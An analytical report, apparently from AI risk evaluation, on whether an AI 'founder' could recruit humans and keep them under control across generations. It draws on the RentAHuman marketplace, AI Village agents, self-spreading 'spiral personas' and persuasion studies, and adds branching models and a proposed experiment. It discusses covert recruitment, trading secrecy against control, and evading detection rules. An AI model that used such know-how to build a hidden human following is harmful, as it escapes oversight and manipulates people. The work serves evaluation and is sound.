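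The study found no evidence that any worker passed a task on to somebody else, but its data could hardly have revealed this. A listing gives the task, the price and the number of places filled, but does not identify who did the work. If a worker paid a cousin to take a photograph, the public record would look the same. The researchers could not see private messages either. Some listings involved a form of recruitment, such as five that offered money for joining financial or cryptocurrency platforms through referral links. Another account advertised for people to sell its automation software. But the study does not record anyone these workers then recruited.

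Mehta and Deshkumar say only 0.8% of the 12,049 places in the listings were filled, though another count in their paper implies about 2.4%. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The researchers suspect that many requesters get free work this way. Some requesters may instead have closed listings they no longer needed, and one trial isn't enough to tell which is more common. A founder who cheats recruits may get one task done for free, but will find it hard to get a second task done.

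A later snapshot suggests that most requesters wanted only one task. YeckehZaare examined 779 listings collected on 31 May, almost all from RentAHuman, and found that only 19.4% asked for work, availability or evidence on separate occasions. Requesters labelled as agents or bots asked for physical action, proof of location or repeated checks in 75.0% of their listings, compared with 55.3% for those labelled human. However, the 72 listings from agents or bots came from only 20 account names, and YeckehZaare chose the comparison after seeing the data.

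*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review from September 2026, found no general protocol for an AI to recruit people, pay them and verify their work. The marketplace shows that an AI could buy single tasks, as the Wagner handler did on Telegram, but not that it could control a second generation of recruits.

### A park clean-up organised by AI agents

A closer parallel to the river clean-up comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which several AI agents pursue a shared goal online. The agents spent five days trying to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* summarizes the effort, but an AI model wrote the summary and it may contain errors.

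Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers. The agents had more success with articles about litter and with people who found the project through social media. Thirteen people signed up, ten for a park in New York and three for one in San Francisco. One supporter, Alice, publicised the project on Tumblr and arranged to bring a group of four. The people she brought in were second-generation recruits of an AI.

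The agents had put their instructions in public files, so Alice's group could read them without relying on her. But the files for the New York park gave the address of a different park, three miles away. An agent noticed the error before the clean-up, and the agents corrected dozens of files. The calendar file also had the wrong date, and email filters quarantined many of the confirmations. Meanwhile the volunteers were making arrangements among themselves, and Alice joked that the robots still had to work out that everyone was coming at noon on Saturday.

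She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative. The agents had inspired her to do something they would welcome but had not asked for. The summary covers the days before the main event, so it cannot show whether her group turned up or followed the instructions there.

An earlier AI Village project aimed to bring 100 people together to celebrate a story. On 18 June 2025, 23 people came to a park in San Francisco, according to AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event*. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* explains that one agent had invented a budget and a contact list while looking for a venue, and that other agents tended to store such inventions in their memories as facts. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes like this, but if the founder is made up of several agents, an error can still spread among them before any human recruit hears the message.

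### Spiral personas

In 2025 some chatbot users began posting long messages in which their chatbots claimed to have awakened. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, called the characters these chatbots adopted "spiral personas" because so many of them wrote about spirals. Users also shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot, and "spores", collections of text meant to preserve a particular persona. Someone who finds a seed online, tries it and posts another takes part in something like a recruitment chain.

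Lopez searched by hand through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and read how their posts changed over time. Almost no cases fitted the pattern before January 2025. Cases multiplied at the start of April, and the vast majority seemed to begin with ChatGPT-4o. Lopez suspects that an update to that model on 27 March caused the increase. When Lopez tried a few seeds, about half produced a persona of the right kind, even in the newer ChatGPT-5.

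This method can show that the behavior exists, but not how common it is. The original post gives neither the number of cases nor the number of people who could have become one. Nobody knows how many people read a seed and ignored it, or tried one and lost interest. Users who refused when their persona asked for help spreading its message would leave nothing on Reddit for Lopez to find. The branching number is therefore unknown.

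Lopez's March 2026 follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, reports that in about 30% of cases, personas started projects with their users, including websites, manifestos and campaigns for AI rights. But that figure applies to people whose posts had already attracted Lopez's attention, and the rate among everyone who met such a persona could be far lower.

Lopez emphasizes the AI's part in the spread, because many users took on projects that seemed out of character and people with very different interests wrote about the same themes. But Lopez thinks most personas probably stumbled on behavior that spreads them rather than planning it. One commenter on the post objected that Lopez wrote too little about what users believed. Someone who thinks a suffering mind needs help has an ordinary reason to pass on its words, just as religious converts have a reason to share scripture.

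*Persona Parasitology* explains the spread by selection. In this account, patterns of text reproduce, and those that get people to repost them become common whatever any persona intends. "Paste if you agree" messages on Facebook spread similarly. *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous blog post, argues that chatbots trained on much the same text may produce similar personas independently, and that a user and a persona often make up the story together.

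These explanations can all be partly right, but they differ on how much a seed transmits. If a seed carries a message, details that appear in only one seed should turn up in the personas it produces. If it only triggers a tendency the model already has, different seeds should produce much the same persona. Lopez found that ChatGPT-4o would talk about the spiral without any seed, which suggests triggering explains at least some of the resemblance. An evaluator who found two users with similar personas therefore could not assume one had influenced the other.

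*Persona Parasitology* also predicted that, if selection was strong, distinct variants would appear by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid public posting. Lopez's March account still describes a mixture of seeds, spores and advocacy similar to that in the original post. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, because the account draws heavily on the same cases.

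None of these cases amounts to control by a founder. Each persona existed in its own user's conversations, and Lopez does not describe any that changed an instruction and got distant users to comply. In one conversation that two chatbots had encoded, Lopez found a posting schedule and a list of roles for recruits, but reports no sign that anyone took up the roles. The cases show that some people will post an AI's words for months without pay, but an AI with a definite aim would still have to get them to do something else when its plans changed.

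### When recruits relay messages through chatbots

Even if an AI founder never speaks to later recruits, people may use their own chatbots to pass on its message. For example, a volunteer might ask a chatbot to explain the clean-up to a friend, and the friend might ask another chatbot to shorten the explanation for a colleague.

*Lost Before Translation* tested long chains of this kind, in which copies of one model relayed a 195-word news story 100 times. The researchers tracked 26 facts through 100 chains. On average, 8.8 facts survived, and most of the loss came in the first 20 steps. The town's name survived in every chain. Quotations, percentages and hedged statements, such as a budget being "likely to increase", disappeared soonest, with half-lives of one to three steps. Asking the model to present the final version to a human reader did not restore the missing facts.

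Few recruitment chains have 100 links. At a constant rate of loss, a fact with a half-life of one step has a 12.5% chance of surviving three links, and one with a half-life of seven steps has a 74% chance. Dates and people's names had half-lives of at least seven steps. A detail such as "Saturday" would therefore probably reach the third generation, but the word "may" in "the council may pay for bins" could easily be lost by then.

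The instructions in this experiment partly explain the losses. They told each model to share "the important parts" of what it had received, so a model that left things out was following them. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) tested the effect of instructions by repeating an earlier experiment with chains of 15 agents. The original prompt told the agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". When the researchers removed that phrase, the messages drifted from their original meaning significantly faster.

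Much of the apparent fidelity in the earlier experiment therefore came from telling the agents to be accurate. The researchers also told some agents to be as inaccurate as possible, and found no significant difference between their chains and those with no instruction about accuracy. The comparison was too imprecise to show that the two were equally bad.

The results also depend on how fidelity is measured. *The PIMMUR Principles* scored how similar each message was in meaning to the original, but a message can keep its general meaning and lose most of its details. In *Lost Before Translation*, similarity was still about 0.78 after two thirds of the facts had been lost. "Come on Saturday" and "come on Sunday" would score as nearly the same, but a volunteer who hears the wrong one will come on the wrong day. An evaluator should count how many individual instructions survive.

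A founder could ask recruits to have their chatbots relay the message accurately, but the recruits decide what to type. A recruit who pastes in the original text and asks for an exact copy will probably get one, while one who asks for a friendlier version may get a cheerful invitation that doesn't mention the farmers.

Chatbots also seem to change a message's tone differently from people. *Lost Before Translation* relayed ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain, and all ended up sounding moderately confident. Strong emotions also faded, but in the human chains, alarm about triclosan outlasted most of the facts. A message relayed by both people and chatbots might lose details at both kinds of link and urgency at the chatbot links, although these experiments did not test mixed chains.

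A damaged version may also look more reliable than the original. People who read the texts that had passed through 100 steps rated them as more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts. A third-generation recruit could therefore trust her instructions more than a first-generation recruit would, while knowing less about what they were.

Language models could play the recruits in studies of these problems, which would be quick and put nobody at risk, but *The PIMMUR Principles* gives reasons for caution. It audited 576 simulations from 350 papers and found that six recent models identified the simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases. A model that recognises a test of obedience may behave as it thinks the test requires. Simulated recruits also have no free time or friendships at stake, so their compliance would be weak evidence of what people would do.

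### Recruits who would rather follow someone else

An AI that messages every recruit still has to compete for influence with the person who recruited them. Alice's group knew her personally, but knew the agents only through her or through text on a website. If the agents had moved the clean-up to Sunday and Alice had insisted on Saturday, her group would probably have come on Saturday. Al-Qaeda eventually lost the Nusra Front despite being in direct contact with its leader.

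None of the AI projects described here tested a conflict of this kind. An evaluator could do so safely with study volunteers. The AI and the recruiter would give different meeting times for a harmless activity, and the evaluator would count how many people followed each. The test would need to include recruits who had known the recruiter for years as well as new acquaintances, because testing only strangers would make the AI look more influential than it is.

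Other recruits may refuse to work for an AI. The RentAHuman data cannot show how many would, because workers there usually cannot tell whether a listing came from one. The site labelled 300 of the 303 listings in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample as coming from a human, including all 99 that arrived through programmatic channels. The park volunteers knew they were working for an AI, and Alice wrote that the project felt like what she had always wanted AI to be. But people who disliked the idea had no reason to sign up, so the enthusiasm of the 13 volunteers is weak evidence of how the public would respond.

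Recruits could also follow an impostor, as Q's followers may have done. One RentAHuman account posted under the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Anyone can choose the name Claude, so a recruit who receives contradictory messages may not know which to believe.

### Closed accounts and replaced models

Direct contact with every recruit makes a movement easier for an AI to steer, but it also creates a single point of failure. An AI that runs on a company's servers can lose contact with every recruit at once if the company closes its account. A human movement whose members depend on their recruiters doesn't have this weakness. A running club, for example, can still meet after its founder's phone stops working. An AI could avoid depending on a model provider by running on a model that anyone can download, but it would still need computers, money and accounts for sending messages, and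 other companies could cut these off.

Companies also replace their models, which may weaken an AI's following without ending it. OpenAI retired ChatGPT-4o on 7 August 2025, then restored it a few days later after users campaigned for its return. CivAI reports that about half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about spirals after the retirement. There was no comparison group, and some of these people might have lost interest anyway. The other half continued, and users had already found ways to carry personas over to other companies' models.

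Recruits who talk to one AI can usually talk to others. One user described believing for six months that ChatGPT might be conscious, until a newer model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.5, challenged the idea. When the user then questioned ChatGPT, it said that it had been trying to please. A human cult leader can try to keep followers away from outsiders, but this may be harder for an AI founder whose recruits can consult another AI on the same phone.

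If a new model took over from the founder, it could read the founder's notes on each recruit, but recruits might not accept it as the same founder. A commenter on Lopez's post said that a short text had recreated one persona in chatbots from several companies, but that models designed to reason at length tended to drop it. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a successor with the founder's notes could still behave differently enough for recruits to notice.

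### Checking work in the physical world

An AI can read a thousand reports from the riverbank in seconds, but it cannot easily tell whether they are true. A photograph of ten full bags does not show who filled them or when, and software can generate a convincing picture of a clean-up that never happened. Luna could monitor its two employees because both worked in one shop, whereas river recruits are spread along a bank with no cameras.

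Requesters on RentAHuman often settled for weak evidence. In YeckehZaare's sample, requesters asked for a photograph in 37.1% of listings. Almost half of the listings involved physical tasks, but only 10.7% of all listings included a request for evidence of where the worker had been, so at least 78% of the physical tasks had no such request. Requesters may have thought stronger evidence wasn't worth the trouble for a small job. A founder could demand more, such as video, location data or repeated checks, but this would increase recruits' exposure, and some would leave.

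More contact also creates more evidence for anyone investigating the founder. If each recruit independently had a 1% chance of handing the AI's messages to the police, the chance that at least one would do so is 32% with 39 recruits in direct contact and 95% with 300. In practice the chances would not be independent, since one alarming instruction could prompt many recruits to report it at once. An AI that has to hide must therefore trade secrecy against control, as covert human groups do.

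Public recruitment is even easier to detect. Mehta and Deshkumar read all 303 listings without logging in, then wrote seven simple rules to pick out suspicious ones, for example by looking for requests to create accounts or move the conversation to another app. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one of them wrongly. The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after studying these 303. A careful requester could also change the wording to avoid being flagged. A harmless-looking task can also serve a purpose that neither the listing nor the worker reveals.

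Records are much less of a risk to an AI that works openly. It could keep a list of recruits, ask them what they had understood, and send someone to look inside the bags. The running club might still only half-fill them, but the AI would find out.

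## Estimating how many recruits remain under control

To predict how many people would still be following an AI founder after several generations, an evaluator needs at least two numbers: the branching number, *b*, and the chance, *f*, that a recruit is under the founder's control if the recruiter is.

Each controlled recruit brings in *b* people, and *bf* of them stay under control on average. Generation *g* therefore has *b*ᵍ members, of whom (*bf*)ᵍ are controlled. The movement grows whenever *b* is above 1, but the number of controlled members grows only if *bf* is above 1. The table shows the results when everyone recruits two people.

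| Generation | All recruits | Controlled if *f* = 0.6 | Controlled if *f* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| First three together | 14 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.2 | 0.1 |

If *f* is 0.4, the founder has lost control of almost everyone by the tenth generation, although the movement has doubled in size with each generation. If *f* is 0.6, the number of controlled recruits does grow, but the tenth generation has six of them among more than a thousand members. Six may be enough if the founder needs that many people to do a job, but they are little use if the movement has to act together or if the other members could discredit the founder.

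The arithmetic is the same as for a detail lost in retelling, but *f* also covers recruits who remember the instruction and ignore it. The estimate assumes that the founder never regains control of a lost branch, which is reasonable only if the founder has no other way to reach the people in it.

### Adding direct contact

Now suppose that the founder reaches a share *c* of each generation directly and controls a share *d* of the people it reaches. Everyone else depends on a recruiter, so they are under control only if the recruiter was and control survived the link. If *s*(*g*) is the controlled share of generation *g*, then

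*s*(*g*) = *cd* + (1 − *c*) × *f* × *s*(*g* − 1)

The founder counts as generation zero, so *s*(0) = 1. If *c* is 0.5, *d* is 0.8 and *f* is 0.6, direct contact contributes 0.4 in every generation, and recruiters contribute 0.3 times the previous generation's share. The controlled share is 0.70 in the first generation, 0.61 in the second and 0.58 in the third, and settles near 0.57. About 8.5 of the first 14 recruits are under control, compared with 4.4 without direct contact. If *f* were only 0.4, about 7.3 would still be under control, so a founder with good direct contact can tolerate unreliable recruiters.

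To control 57% of the tenth generation, the founder has to keep reaching half of each generation, which means 512 people in the tenth. A founder who could keep in touch with only four people per generation would control about 5% of the tenth. An AI's ability to hold many conversations at once would therefore matter more as the movement grew, provided the AI could find out who the recruits were.

The formula also assumes that a message from the founder works equally well whatever the recruiter wants. Suppose the founder controls 90% of the people it reaches if their recruiter is loyal, but only 50% if the recruiter is not. The controlled share then falls to 56% in the third generation and settles at 50%. An evaluator who measured *d* only among the friends of loyal recruits would miss this decline.

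### What the averages hide

An average branching number can be badly wrong for later generations. *Branching Dynamics of Viral Information Spreading* (Iribarren and Moro, 2011) tracked emails in which people in eleven European countries recommended a company's newsletter for a chance to win a laptop. In total, 31,183 people sent or received these emails. People who started a trail of recommendations sent 2.51 each on average. Only 8.4% of recipients sent any themselves, and those who did sent an average of 2.96, so recipients passed the message to about 0.25 others each on average.

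An evaluator who took 2.51 as the branching number would have predicted about 25 recipients over three generations for each person who started a trail, but the rates that Iribarren and Moro measured give 3.3. The rate among recipients also varied from 0.15 in France to 0.40 in Spain, though the campaigns differed only in language. An evaluator should therefore measure *b* separately for later generations and among people like those the founder would recruit.

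Multiplying average *b* by average *f* can mislead too, because the people who recruit most may be the least obedient. Suppose that half of the controlled recruits bring in three people each and keep 40% of them under control, while the other half bring in one each and keep 80%. Multiplying the averages, 2 and 0.6, gives 1.2 controlled successors per controlled recruit. But the first half actually average 1.2 and the second half 0.8, so the true figure is 1.0 and the number under control does not grow. Counting the controlled successors of each controlled recruit is safer.

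If the founder is an AI, *f* probably also changes after the first link, when people take over the recruiting. If the AI controlled 90% of its own recruits but human recruiters kept only 50% of theirs, and everyone recruited two people, each generation would have an average of 1.8 controlled recruits. Someone who tested only the AI would wrongly predict rapid growth.

Finally, *c* counts the people the founder reaches but doesn't identify them. Recruits who answer the founder's messages may be the ones who would have followed instructions anyway, in which case *d* will look high even though the contact has little effect.

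### What current evaluations measure

Most evaluations of AI persuasion published in 2025 and 2026 measure effects only on the person in the conversation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the US, the UK and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model, or read cards that argued one side. The researchers recorded whether participants changed their minds and whether they then acted, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

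In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear, when the researchers had told it to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when they had given it only a goal. Participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two groups. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to estimate an AI's influence, even over the people it recruits directly. Akbulut and colleagues note that their study covers conversations between one person and one AI, and only partly addresses the manipulation of groups.

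Other studies have similar limits. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined the financial and emotional decisions of 233 participants. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* describes experiments on political attitudes with 19 models and over 76,000 people. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would agree to argue for harmful causes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost always refused on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A refusal could prevent a recruitment chain from starting, but the test did not measure what people would do if one started.

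Two studies come closer to measuring what people pass on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could change belief substantially in either direction. Its arguments against the theory also had a large effect on the mock social media posts participants wrote, but its arguments for the theory had little effect on them. People may therefore come to believe something without being willing to repeat it in public, perhaps because it would embarrass them. An AI founder with a disreputable cause could win many first-generation recruits who bring in very few others.

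*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 83 people who talked with a chatbot and then with a human. Participants whose chatbot had always agreed with them expressed agreement in 49% of their later exchanges, compared with 31% for those whose chatbot had always disagreed. The chatbot's manner thus seemed to carry over into the next conversation. However, the human partner was a research assistant following a script, so the experiment could not show whether participants persuaded anyone.

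Despite its title, *Persuasion Propagation* (2026) tests whether persuading an AI agent changes how the agent later does coding and web research. None of these evaluations follows a message from an AI through one person to another and records what the second person does.

### Why a persuasion rate cannot supply *f*

A figure from a single conversation may be a poor substitute for the missing estimate of *f*. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI. If *f* were 0.48 and everyone recruited two people, *bf* would be 0.96, slightly too low for growth.

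But the human persuaders in the same experiments, who are a better guide to later links, converted only 24% to 34% of opponents. Those figures can't be used as *f* either, because the persuaders were talking to strangers who disagreed with them, while recruits mostly approach friends, many of whom are already sympathetic. Supporting a policy is also much less demanding than giving up a Saturday and then switching to Sunday when the founder gives the instruction.

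Compliance depends on who is asked as well as what they are asked to do. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did. A test on opponents could therefore underestimate how many sympathetic friends would act. Such a test also measures the increase over a comparison group, not the total share who comply. If 30% of people would have signed anyway and 50% sign after the conversation, the effect is 20 percentage points, but half of the people do what the AI wanted. Neither number measures how many would follow the next instruction.

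About four and a half months after the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues detected no effect of either the AI or the canvassers on a new decision to donate. So a founder who needs recruits to keep acting for months cannot rely on a rate measured within minutes of the conversation.

Recruitment also depends on whether people are willing to have a conversation meant to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, it moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. Kalla points out that a chatbot cannot force its users into the more effective kind of conversation. An experiment that pays people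 to have that conversation may therefore overstate how many recruits an AI would win outside the experiment.

### An experiment with three generations

Researchers could measure *f* directly with a lawful, harmless task. For example, volunteers could count the litter bins on a public street near their home to show the council where more are needed. The founder would ask them to go on Saturday, include broken bins and photograph nobody.

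The founder would be an AI in some groups and a human organiser with the same information in others. Each founder would recruit two volunteers, who could each invite two acquaintances, who could each invite two more. Stopping there would limit each founder to 14 recruits. The invitations could work like the paid coupons in public-health surveys. *Novel Sampling Design for Respondent-driven Sampling* (2016) explains that referrals in such surveys can get stuck within one part of a population, so the first volunteers should come from different communities.

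Everyone would consent before hearing about the task, knowing that the organiser might be an AI and that they could leave at any time. Researchers would check the AI's messages before it sent them. The consent form should not contain the founder's instructions, since that would give every recruit an accurate copy.

Researchers would randomly assign each tree to one of two arrangements. In the chain-only trees, the founder would speak only to its two recruits. In the others, the founder would also message a randomly chosen half of the second and third generations. On Thursday, the founders of a randomly chosen half of the trees would move the count to Sunday, and the other founders would confirm Saturday.

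| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Recall | Ask recruits to write down the instructions without prompts |
| Purpose | Describe a situation the instructions did not cover and ask what the founder would want |
| Conduct | Compare each recruit's count with the researchers' own count of the same street |
| Response to a change | Record which day each recruit goes |

Researchers should ask about recall and purpose after the weekend, because asking earlier could remind people of what they had forgotten. They should also record whether each recruit received the new date, to separate those who never heard about Sunday from those who ignored it.

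The founder confirms Saturday in half of the trees to show how many people would have gone on Sunday without being asked. If 65% go on Sunday when the founder asks them to and 15% go when it confirms Saturday, the instruction accounts for 50 percentage points. Without this comparison, an evaluator would count people who were just busy on Saturday as having followed the instruction.

To estimate *f* for human recruiters, the evaluator would calculate the share of chain-only recruits who followed the new instruction, counting only those whose recruiter also followed it. Some of that agreement will come from friends being alike rather than from what the recruiter said. This does not matter for predicting a similar movement, but *f* could be lower if recruiters had to approach strangers.

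Chains that mix people and AI are already feasible. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), researchers passed stories through four stages (planning, writing, reviewing and revising), with a person or an AI at each. They used a platform called PsyNet to coordinate hundreds of people. However, the contributors were trying to be creative and had no founder to obey.

The experiment would be a poor way to estimate *b*, because payments and coupons would affect how many people each volunteer recruited. It would also cover only one easy task over a few days. Measuring control during a long campaign would require giving volunteers further instructions over several months, including some inconvenient ones.

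### Dropout and dependence

Some recruits will stop answering, and they are probably less obedient than those who reply. Suppose eight people join in the third generation, four report back, and three of those four followed the new instruction. Then 75% of those who replied were under control, but the figure for all eight could be from 38% to 88%, depending on what the other four did. An evaluator should report that range, and could narrow it by watching the streets instead of relying on replies.

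Dropout also prevents later recruitment: if a first-generation recruit quits before inviting anyone, the tree can lose six further members. If direct contact prevents this, it may bring in many half-committed people who would otherwise never have joined. A contact tree might then have five of its 12 recruits under control, while a chain-only tree has three of six. Because the contact tree has more people under control but a lower share, the evaluator should report both the number and the share. The evaluator should also count every tree under the arrangement to which it was assigned.

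Recruits in the same tree share recruiters, so their outcomes are not independent. If the outcomes of any two recruits in a tree have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,400 people in a hundred full trees give only about as much information as 286 unrelated people. *The PIMMUR Principles* dealt with the same problem in its chains of AI agents with a statistical model that treated messages from one chain as related.

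Adding people to a referral tree may improve an estimate only slightly. Rohe (2015), in *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects*, analysed surveys in which participants refer their friends. The result depends on a number, λ, that is close to 1 when a population divides into groups that seldom mix. If each person refers two others and λ is above about 0.71, extra participants in the same tree add much less information than usual. When λ is 0.8, halving the standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty, takes about 8.6 times as many people instead of the usual four times. In the worst cases in Rohe's simulations, a method that ignored branching produced ranges that should have contained the true value 90% of the time but did so only about 10% of the time.

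The evaluator should therefore run many small trees, calculate one result for each, and compare the averages. Comparing whole trees also accounts for recruits who hear from the founder and may tell friends who did not. Comparing those recruits with their friends would understate the benefit of direct contact, while comparing separate trees counts the benefit to both groups.

If the controlled share has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across trees, about 25 trees per arrangement would give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between arrangements. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 100 trees per arrangement. Many trees will die out before the third generation, so researchers would have to start more trees to learn about later links.

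Even a good estimate of *f* would not support long forecasts. If the experiment puts *f* between 0.5 and 0.7 and everyone recruits two people, the first three generations would contain between 3 and 6 controlled recruits in total, but the tenth generation alone could contain anywhere from 1 to 29.
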